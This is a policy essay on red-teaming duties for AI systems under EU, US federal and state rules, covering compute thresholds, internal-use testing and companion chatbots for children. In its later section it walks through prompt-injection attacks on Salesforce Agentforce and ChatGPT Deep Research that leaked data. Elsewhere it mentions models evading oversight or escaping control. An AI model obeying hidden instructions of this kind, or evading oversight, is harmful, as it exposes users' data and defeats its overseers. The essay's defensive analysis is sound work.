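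Some permissions can't be narrowed without making the agent useless. An assistant that answers customers' emails has to read what strangers write and send replies, and a prescribing system has to prescribe. Even when it stays within its permissions, an agent can send the wrong file to the right person or prescribe an approved cream to someone who should not use it. No access control would stop either action, because the agent is allowed to do both. An undo function won't help much once the customer has opened the file.

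Whether a company must red-team a system should depend on the permissions the system still has after the company has restricted them. If an agent can only draft letters for a person to send, the company needs only a quick check that it can't send them. An agent that can send letters on its own, to anyone, from a mailbox full of private correspondence should be red-teamed before deployment.

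## Should a model be tested for what it can do, wherever it is used?

A company can restrict its own agent, but it can't control what everyone else does with the same model. Thousands of businesses may build products on it, and anyone with an account can ask it for help. If it can find unknown flaws in banking software, thieves can use it to find them, and so can the bank's engineers. That danger exists before anyone has chosen a use for the model, which is the argument for making developers test its capabilities before release.

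The EU requires such testing for the most capable models. The US government only asks for it, while California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish their plans.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which can do many kinds of work and are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their providers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, expressly including adversarial testing. This leaves providers no room to argue that they need not attack their own product, as the maker of a recruitment tool could under Article 15.

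Article 51 puts a model in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the Act presumes it for any model whose training took more than 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. The provider of a model above this threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can add a model below it based on factors such as its test results and number of users.

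The Commission published the details in a Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and has to show compliance by other means.

The Code requires signatories to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and large-scale manipulation of people. It lists red-teaming as one possible method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much the model helps people do something dangerous. Testers should have access to a version with few safeguards, if one exists, because an attacker may be able to remove the safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

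Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. The exception for failed searches is too generous, because few people can competently test whether a model helps build biological weapons, and a company that pays badly or demands harsh confidentiality terms could easily fail to attract them.

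The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports.

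The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, listed external evaluation among the subjects of the requests, so the companies may have to explain which outsiders attacked their models in testing and what those testers were allowed to see.

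### Washington's classified threshold

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, takes a narrower approach, and developers take part voluntarily. It directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that reaches a secret threshold on this benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

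The order measures the danger directly, so an efficient small model could qualify. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train its model on the test. But a model that was mediocre at hacking and excellent at designing pathogens would not meet a cyber threshold.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency could notice a mistake. The federation wants government-funded research centres, such as those MITRE runs, to assess the models first. These centres already have secure buildings and don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is sensible, although it would add time to a process that gives the government only 30 days with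 each model.

### What three states ask for

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act starts to apply in January 2027, and Illinois has enacted SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's law shows how much testing this approach involves. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify catastrophic risks, when they consider a capability dangerous, and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model of that size, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each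 violation.

The law does not specify any test. It holds companies to the testing they promise, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. A company that promises three months of outside red-teaming and delivers two would break the law, while one that promises a brief internal review and carries it out would comply. The maximum penalty for a company that only just meets the revenue limit is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

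Defenders of this approach argue that nobody yet knows which tests to require. AEI calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy by letting companies design their own practices and letting officials check their claims. This plan was reasonable in 2025, but it is less convincing for cyberattacks now that models have broken into real companies. Legislators now have enough evidence to require a test for that danger, even if they leave the method open.

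### Proposals in Congress

No federal law yet requires developers to submit their models for evaluation. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and others introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require independent audits and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In mid-September, Saxena reported that none of the AI bills approved by House committees had reached the floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

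Anthropic has circulated a rival draft under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report a catastrophic risk. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the department would then have to persuade a federal judge to block the model. It could do so only if the model threatened at least $1 billion in damage or around 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control.

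The main difference for red-teaming is that the FRONTIER Act would set standards and license evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Self-certification is a serious flaw because the developer chooses and may pay its evaluator. A red team that finds nothing costs less and delays nothing, so a developer would tend to hire it again. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on security and containment failures better than the FRONTIER Act's.

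Both proposals would override the three state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has since conceded that the company's wording on this was not precise enough and promised to revise it. The White House has launched a safety pact with AI companies, but TechSpot reports that it is only "morally binding".

### What a compute threshold catches

Laws use training compute because developers can estimate it before they finish a model and inspectors can check it against records of chips and running time. A common estimate multiplies six operations by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) and the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have used about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold. A developer with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would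 reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290 if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

Whether a model reaches a legal computing threshold can depend on which computing is counted. Under the preamble to the EU Act, the total includes all computing meant to improve the model before deployment, such as initial training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. California's law includes the original training run and later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, but it does not mention artificial data. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on initial training, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 on having another model write practice problems. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 under the EU Act but arguably 9 × 10^25 under California's law, which is below the state's threshold.

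Neither law counts the computing a model uses to answer questions. A developer can make its model more dangerous by running it for an hour on a question instead of a minute, without adding to the total that either law counts.

These details became much more important in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that AI companies normally keep secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic included reinforcement learning and other later training in this figure. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more.

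The table shows how the main rules would apply to three models of different sizes.

| Rule | 8 × 10^24 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations | 2 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (10^25) | Only if the Commission designates it | Presumed to be in the class | Presumed to be in the class |
| California and New York (10^26) | No | No | Yes, if the developer is large enough |
| Anthropic's proposal (10^25) | No | Yes | Yes |
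| Executive Order 14409 (classified cyber test) | Depends on the result | Depends on the result | Depends on the result |

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore used too little training compute to meet California's definition, which starts above 10^26 operations. Many probably meet the EU presumption, which starts above 10^25, but Anthropic says some used considerably less than 10^26, so a few could be below the EU threshold too. If the company has trained even one model above 10^26, it still has to publish a framework in California, but it doesn't have to publish the risk summary for each smaller model.

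Anthropic thinks a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs is too high and has recommended 10^25 since June. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks regulation did not cover the Hugging Face incident because it relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals.

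David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden start-ups far from the frontier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that leading models use about 10^27, or 100 times as much. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure, though other companies may train much larger models. His concern about cost is still fair, because computing gets cheaper and more companies will cross any fixed threshold each year.

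But the same trend makes a high threshold dangerous. If better methods let a developer get the same result with a third of the computing, a model that would have needed 2 × 10^26 operations needs about 7 × 10^25 and no longer meets California's definition, even though it is no safer. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models with the same capabilities, and it would also cover more harmless models each time.

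A single compute threshold is also too crude to cover every danger. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a specialised model can learn to design proteins with far less computing than a chatbot needs. Compute is a reasonable way to pick out models for a first look, but falling below a threshold is poor evidence that a model doesn't need one.

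### Measuring the capability itself

An alternative is to test models for dangerous abilities. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, define frontier AI by its capabilities and set no fixed cutoff for computing power. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to set capability thresholds in advance, and to evaluate and red-team the model before deployment.

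Capability evaluation is separate from red-teaming. It measures the most a model can do with good tools, skilled prompting and no safeguards. A red team then attacks the version that customers will receive, to find out whether an outsider can get at that ability. If a model can't help design a pathogen, the red team doesn't need to spend a month trying to get past its refusals to do so.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group set up by leading developers, describes a demanding test of what a model can do in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Researchers ask novices to carry out the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how many succeed. The comparison measures how much the model adds to what people could already do with a search engine.

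Such trials are slow and often inconclusive. Suppose 3 of 30 people succeed without the model and 9 of 30 succeed with it. The success rate has tripled, but even if the model made no difference, a gap that large in either direction would occur by chance about 10% of the time. A developer could call the result insignificant and a regulator could call it alarming, so they should agree before the trial on how strong the evidence has to be. Given the possible harm, a regulator should accept weaker evidence than a scientific journal would require.

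Capability tests also go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that models are getting harder to measure as they improve. Suppose evaluators can only challenge a new model with tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. To time three experts on each of 100 such tasks, they would have to pay for 8,100 hours of work, or about four working years. If they reuse easier tasks, every strong model gets nearly full marks and the test no longer separates them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has argued that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role that governments and companies expect of them.

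Some researchers have suggested pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text before its later training, as a cheaper measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength, but notes that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Loss would be an even worse trigger for red-teaming than for slowing development, because two models can predict text equally well but differ greatly in how well they break into computers.

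Someone also has to decide which results count as dangerous, and companies already do this in their own safety frameworks. They know their models best, but a developer that sets its own threshold can raise it when a profitable model gets close. Outside evaluators don't fully solve this if the developer controls what they can publish. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and describe the important ones.

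Ideally, a public body would set the thresholds and publish them in general terms but keep the test questions secret. People could then debate whether the thresholds were right without learning how to build anything dangerous. The developer could run most of the tests, as long as an evaluator it did not choose repeated a sample of them.

### One test for the model, or one for each use?

The best argument for testing the model itself is that some dangers are the same wherever it is used. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is as dangerous in a tutoring app as on a travel website. If 2,000 companies build on it, making each of them hire chemists to test it would waste a lot of money and spread knowledge of the most effective attacks to 2,000 red teams. Only the developer can retrain the model, and usually only the developer has a version without safeguards. If the model's weights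 will be downloadable, testing before release is also the last real chance to catch a problem, because nobody can recall the copies.

People who prefer to test each use reply that most harm depends on the setting. Qiao and colleagues themselves put much of the risk in tools, permissions and working processes rather than in individual outputs. A developer can't know in advance that a hospital will connect its model to a pharmacy, and it has no access to the hospital's records. The comparison by Wicaksono and colleagues showed that attacks on a model poorly predict attacks on a system built from it. Capability can also be a misleading guide to risk. A small, old model that drafts letters for a clinic can send one patient's diagnosis to another, even though training it took far fewer than 10^25 operations. One of the most powerful models in the world may only be correcting spelling.

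The disagreement is mostly about whether a tester can recognise the danger without knowing the use. A tester can do this for nerve agents, so the developer should test for that danger once, thoroughly. Recognising a leak of medical records requires knowing the use, so the clinic or its supplier should still test, even if the developer's result was good. Supporters of model-level tests are wrong when they treat a pass as proof that everything built on the model is safe. It is also a mistake to assume, as supporters of use-level tests sometimes do, that a model is safe if no dangerous use has been approved, because criminals can use it without approval.

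Customers who modify a model create a gap between the two kinds of test. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations, which hardly any customer would exceed. Yet much less fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes by accident. The customer should at least rerun a set of the developer's old attacks after fine-tuning. This would take a few hours and show whether the safeguards the developer tested still work.

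### Testing before internal use

Some of the most capable models have not been released to customers. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes an Anthropic chart that includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Engineers can use such models on important code and computers for months before any release, so a rule that requires testing only at release would come too late.

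European law is unclear on this, which is one reason lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble adds that using a model for purely internal processes does not normally count as placing it on the market, but also that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A preamble can help a court interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself. The Commission has a better case for applying the duties to internal use when the company also sells the model, because Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use.

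California's law deals with internal use more clearly. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments to the state, normally every three months. But these requirements apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and by the time a summary arrives, the company may have moved on to a newer model. The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 is counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, a stage that a model used only inside the company might never reach.

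Anthropic plans to go further voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes embedding evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to internal systems comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. They could see a model before it had done any damage, although Anthropic could also ask them to leave.

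Developers can reasonably object that they have to use a model to test it. They may also produce a new version every few days during training, and no red team could spend 20 business days on each. A workable duty would therefore depend on what the company is about to let the model do. Researchers could question a new version freely on isolated machines once somebody had confirmed the isolation worked. Before the model received live passwords or permission to change shared code, a red team would check whether it used credentials it had merely come across, tried to leave its assigned workspace, or followed instructions hidden in a web page. The company would repeat these attacks when a later version scored well above the tested one or when the company gave the model more access. The Code of Practice already calls for lighter evaluations at similar points during development, so European developers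 would mainly have to add real attacks to those evaluations.

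## Should medium-impact systems with sensitive data or vulnerable users be red-teamed too?

Some systems meet none of the criteria for red-teaming discussed so far. A companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or partner, may run on a modest model, have no power to spend money or delete files, and fall outside every high-risk sector. Yet a lonely 13-year-old may talk to it for three hours a night. Whether to red-team it depends on how badly it could hurt someone, whether cheaper tests would find the same faults, and how much red-teaming would cost.

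### Four kinds of system outside the lists

Medium-impact systems are those that handle sensitive data or serve vulnerable people but are not on the legal high-risk lists. The table shows four common kinds and their usual status under the EU AI Act.

| System | Who or what is at risk | Why it usually stays outside | What could bring it inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion or wellbeing chatbot | Lonely or suicidal users, intimate confessions | Friendship and self-help are not listed uses | Reading emotions from a voice or face, or treating a named illness |
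| Homework tutor | Children | Helping someone study alone is not a listed use | A school using it to grade pupils |
| Assistant that reads mail or customer files | Private data | General office work is not a listed use | Ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers |
| Benefits-advice bot | People who depend on the money | It explains the rules but decides nothing | A public authority using it to judge eligibility |

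The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of the list, explains most of these gaps. One member state asked whether self-help chatbots should count as high-risk. The Commission replied that most fit none of the listed uses, that those marketed for a specific condition are probably medical devices, and that the most harmful may already be illegal under the Act's ban on manipulation. It chose to monitor the rest. For tutoring tools that people use on their own, it found little evidence of serious risk and no incidents. It also promised to monitor systems that manage access to welfare benefits, because several respondents to its consultation thought the list covered them poorly.

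There is little evidence behind this caution. The European Commission searched a database of 3,791 incidents, drawn mostly from news stories. A child who confides in an AI homework tutor and gets bad advice is unlikely to make the news. The search also covered incidents only up to May 2025, before the best-known lawsuit over a teenager's death, which his parents filed that August.

Even with better evidence, the Commission might be unable to add AI companions to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 7 lets it add uses only within the eight existing areas, and companionship isn't one of them. The Commission doesn't have to review those areas until August 2028. The Act's emotion-recognition category covers only systems that use biometric data, so a companion may be high-risk if it infers sadness from a user's voice, but not if it infers it from typed words.

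The ban on manipulation is a weak substitute. The European consumer organisation BEUC tried out the AI companions Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, and its *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) concludes that the ban is hard to apply to them, partly because it requires "significant harm", which often leaves out psychological harm. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found no EU framework specific to AI companions, although data-protection and platform laws may cover some of what these products do.

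A mail assistant that can send messages on its own should already be red-teamed because of its autonomy. The medium-impact version only reads, summarises and drafts. This restriction protects data less than it seems to, because researchers have made assistants leak data without getting them to send a message.

### Grave harm, many users and few complaints

These systems can harm one person as severely as a system used in a hospital can. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes a law that California named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. In their lawsuit, his parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a single week to launch GPT-4o sooner. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

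In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children before and after release. The inquiry gathers information and doesn't accuse the companies of breaking the law, but the FTC probably wouldn't have needed it if they had already published good answers.

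Small failure rates matter because so many people use these products. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of them, that would be about 12,000 people a week. AI companions are also popular with teenagers. The non-profit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 and found that 72% had tried one.

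Many of these users also can't easily notice a failure. A ten-year-old may think it normal for a chatbot friend to get upset whenever she logs off. A customer whose file leaks through a bank's assistant doesn't see the leak, because it happens in someone else's conversation. If a benefits bot wrongly tells someone he doesn't qualify, he may not apply, so no agency will record a refusal. A company that waits for complaints will therefore learn about some of its system's worst faults late or never.

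That is a good reason to test before release, but the tests may not need an adversary. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a news site, asked New York City's chatbot for small businesses plain questions. It told them that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, both of which are illegal. Anyone who knew the law could have found these mistakes by asking ordinary questions. For a benefits-advice bot that keeps no personal data, testing with a list of such questions should come first, and may be nearly enough.

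### Posing as a teenager

Ordinary test questions work less well on companion bots, because users bring them bad ideas and want support. In a 2025 study in *JMIR Mental Health*, Boston psychiatrist Andrew Clark presented ten therapy and companion bots with three fictional teenagers in distress. Each teenager asked every bot to endorse two harmful plans, such as leaving school or avoiding all human contact for a month. The bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32%. Four bots endorsed at least half of the proposals they were given, and none opposed all of them.

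With only 60 proposals, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 45%, and Clark chose the bots for convenience. But the design was good because he wrote realistic characters and made them push for approval, as a red-teamer would. A list of factual questions leaves out that pressure.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) ran a larger test of ChatGPT in 2025. Its researchers opened accounts as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly through the interface for software developers and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. That figure is a better measure of the model than of the consumer app, because the developer interface lacks some of the app's protections and has no record of the user's age. CCDH, which campaigns for stricter rules, judged the responses itself.

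Two other advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, spent 50 hours in 2025 talking to Character.AI characters through accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The groups chose the 50 characters, so the rate isn't an estimate for the average child. But it shows how quickly a child could encounter harmful interactions, which the company could have learned before release from a week or two of similar testing.

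CCDH (2026) argues that Anthropic's Claude proves guardrails can work, and that most companies choose not to use them. The second claim is hard to verify from outside, because a company may have tried to build effective guardrails and failed. But if one developer's chatbot refuses requests that others fulfill, a regulator can reasonably ask the other developers to explain the difference.

### Conversations that go wrong slowly

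Chatbots can fail in long conversations in ways they don't in short ones. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might refer someone to a crisis line at first, then give a dangerous answer many messages later. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab reported a similar pattern after testing four leading chatbots while posing as teenagers. The chatbots responded fairly well to single, explicit statements about mental illness but much worse when the signs came out gradually. A bill before the U.S. Congress includes a finding that extended conversations degrade safeguards, though this is a statement by legislators, not an experimental result.

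An AI companion can harm a vulnerable user over time even if no single message is wrong. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her, promises always to be there, and invites her back whenever she feels misunderstood. A tester who marked each reply as safe or unsafe would probably pass all of them, even though after three months the child may have stopped confiding in anyone else.

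A red team can test for this by simulating the three months. One AI plays the child and sends 50 messages a day to the companion, with the companion's memory switched on. A hundred simulated children would send 450,000 messages, which a computer could generate in days. The testers would then compare the first week with the last. They could count how often the companion suggests talking to a parent or friend, how often it objects when the child wants to leave, and how often it agrees with her. A child psychologist would read a sample of the conversations, because an AI grader might miss the same things the companion does.

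Simulated children don't form attachments, so testing with them can show that a companion encourages dependency but not how many real children would become dependent. Roeingh points out that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and that comforting a lonely teenager is part of what makes the product useful. A red team can't find the exact point at which comfort becomes harmful, but it can start by looking for clear problems, such as a companion that begs a child not to go to bed.

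### Assistants that leak what they read

Assistants that hold private data need red-teaming because of prompt injection. In several attacks, including EchoLeak on Microsoft's Copilot, researchers got office assistants to leak private files.

In September 2025, the security company Noma disclosed an attack on Agentforce, an AI assistant from Salesforce, whose software many companies use to keep customer records. Noma put hidden instructions in the description box of a public web form for new enquiries. When an employee later asked the assistant about that enquiry, it followed the instructions, looked up other customers' details and added them to the web address of an image. Loading the image sent the details to Noma. Salesforce restricted which websites the assistant could contact, but its list of allowed sites included one whose registration had expired, which Noma bought for $5.

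Another security company, Radware, announced an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool the same month. The researchers sent an email containing invisible text to an inbox that its owner had connected to the tool. When the owner asked for a summary of his messages, the tool collected personal details from them and sent the details to an outside address. It sent them from OpenAI's computers rather than the owner's, so his employer's security software would not have detected the transfer. After some trial and error, Radware got the attack to work every time.

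Both companies sell security products, and both demonstrated their attacks in test conditions, with no known victims. Salesforce and OpenAI fixed the faults. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often criminals steal data this way, but good evidence that ordinary testing can miss such attacks. A trial with 10,000 genuine enquiries would not have found Noma's attack, because genuine customers don't write instructions to the assistant. The attack also worked with an assistant that could only read data and load an image, so developers shouldn't exempt an assistant from red-teaming just because it never sends email.

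AI products can leak data through ordinary security flaws. In January 2026, two security researchers found that Bondu, which makes a talking toy for small children, had left more than 50,000 chat transcripts open to anyone who logged in with a Google account. A penetration tester would probably have found this quickly, but a red team that only talked to the toy would have missed it. Makers of such products need both kinds of test.

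### What new child-protection laws require

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. All twelve require a protocol that detects signs of suicide or self-harm and refers the user to help. A company can write such a protocol without checking that it works. A red team would test it with the kind of hint people really give. For example, a user might ask who would look after her dog if she weren't around. If the chatbot responds by recommending a kennel, the protocol has failed, even if it responds correctly to the word "suicide". Oregon also requires further help, based on clinical best practice, for users who continue to express suicidal thoughts after the first referral, so testers there would need to continue the conversation past that point.

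California has gone furthest towards compulsory testing. Its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026, and Governor Newsom signed a stronger one, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, on 10 September. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the new law's additions include time limits and restricted memory that only a parent can change. It also makes companies liable if they don't take reasonable steps to prevent self-harm content, romantic role-play, excessive flattery, and manipulative messages that isolate children from family and friends.

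The testing provisions begin in July 2027. An operator must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion, according to the official digest of the law (CalMatters, 2026). The assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each listed harm. Independent auditors must then check whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury.

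This is close to a duty to red-team, but it has two gaps. The phrase "any evaluation" could mean that an operator must evaluate every harm, or only that it must report whatever evaluations it did. And an auditor who checks policies might never talk to the chatbot. The liability provisions partly fill these gaps, since a company that never tried to get romantic messages from its product would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to prevent them. The Attorney General can request an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential, so parents will not be able to use the reports to compare products.

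Connecticut's law, which takes effect in 2027, uses a different standard. Tobey and colleagues explain that a company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. This could put a company that red-teams honestly at a disadvantage, because a company that finds a problem can clearly foresee the harm, while one that never tested might argue that it could not. A court would probably reject that argument now that several studies have found the same faults, but legislators could remove the incentive to skip testing by requiring red-teaming.

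The word "capable" is also too strict. With enough attempts, a skilled red team can get almost any chatbot to produce something on a long list of harms, so if the word were read literally, nearly all of them would be kept from children. In 2025, California's legislature passed a similar bill, which the California State Assembly describes as covering companion chatbots "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or engaging children in sexual conversations. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its restrictions were too broad, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A workable rule would limit how often a determined but ordinary teenager could get a harmful reply, so that a company could pass by improving its product.

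New York enacted a law in October 2026 that bans 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, such as pretending to be human. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, which gives companies about two months to check their products. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), still a bill, would require independent audits nationwide.

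### The European proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would restrict social media accounts for children under 15. Article 14 would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use to assess the risks before deployment and avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that technology companies would have to prove their services are safe by design. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text. According to Uuk, the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed companions as a possible subject for its work in November.

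Nobody can reliably predict dependency from a design document, so a serious risk assessment would need something like the simulated three months. Testers should also check the memory rule, under which a chatbot could not, by default, reuse what a child told it in earlier conversations unless safety required it. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening. If the chatbot no longer has that information the next morning, it may misunderstand her next message. Tests should therefore confirm that the chatbot retains disclosures like this one but not ordinary details such as her favourite song.

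The proposal exempts micro and small companies from monitoring their products after release, though not from the assessment beforehand. This helps small firms, but an exemption based on the number of children who use the product would make more sense. A small company in EU law has fewer than 50 staff, and 20 people can run an app with a million users. If dependency takes months to appear, a company that doesn't monitor its product after release is unlikely to see it.

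### Can a provider prove its safeguards without attacking them?

The AI Act's ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026. It can cover ordinary image tools with inadequate safeguards, but only if users can get such images without significant technical modification. Cooley notes that the ban also covers products already on the market, with no exemption like the one for older high-risk systems.

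Users may need little skill to misuse a system. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and it often complied. From a sample of 20,000 images, CCDH estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days. Many showed people in underwear or swimwear, which the European ban may not cover because it is limited to realistic images of intimate parts or sexual activity. But a tester could have found the problem before launch by uploading a holiday photograph and typing a one-sentence request.

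The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests several safeguards in its preamble, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work.

Some providers could meet that standard without a red team. If a product can draw only bar charts, its design is proof enough. A company that builds on another developer's image generator might rely partly on that developer's tests, but it would still need to check its own version, because its settings may have weakened the filter. A provider could also test the filter with a fixed list of forbidden requests, but that wouldn't show whether it blocks new wordings. Waiting for complaints is the worst option, because by the time someone complains, their image may already be circulating.

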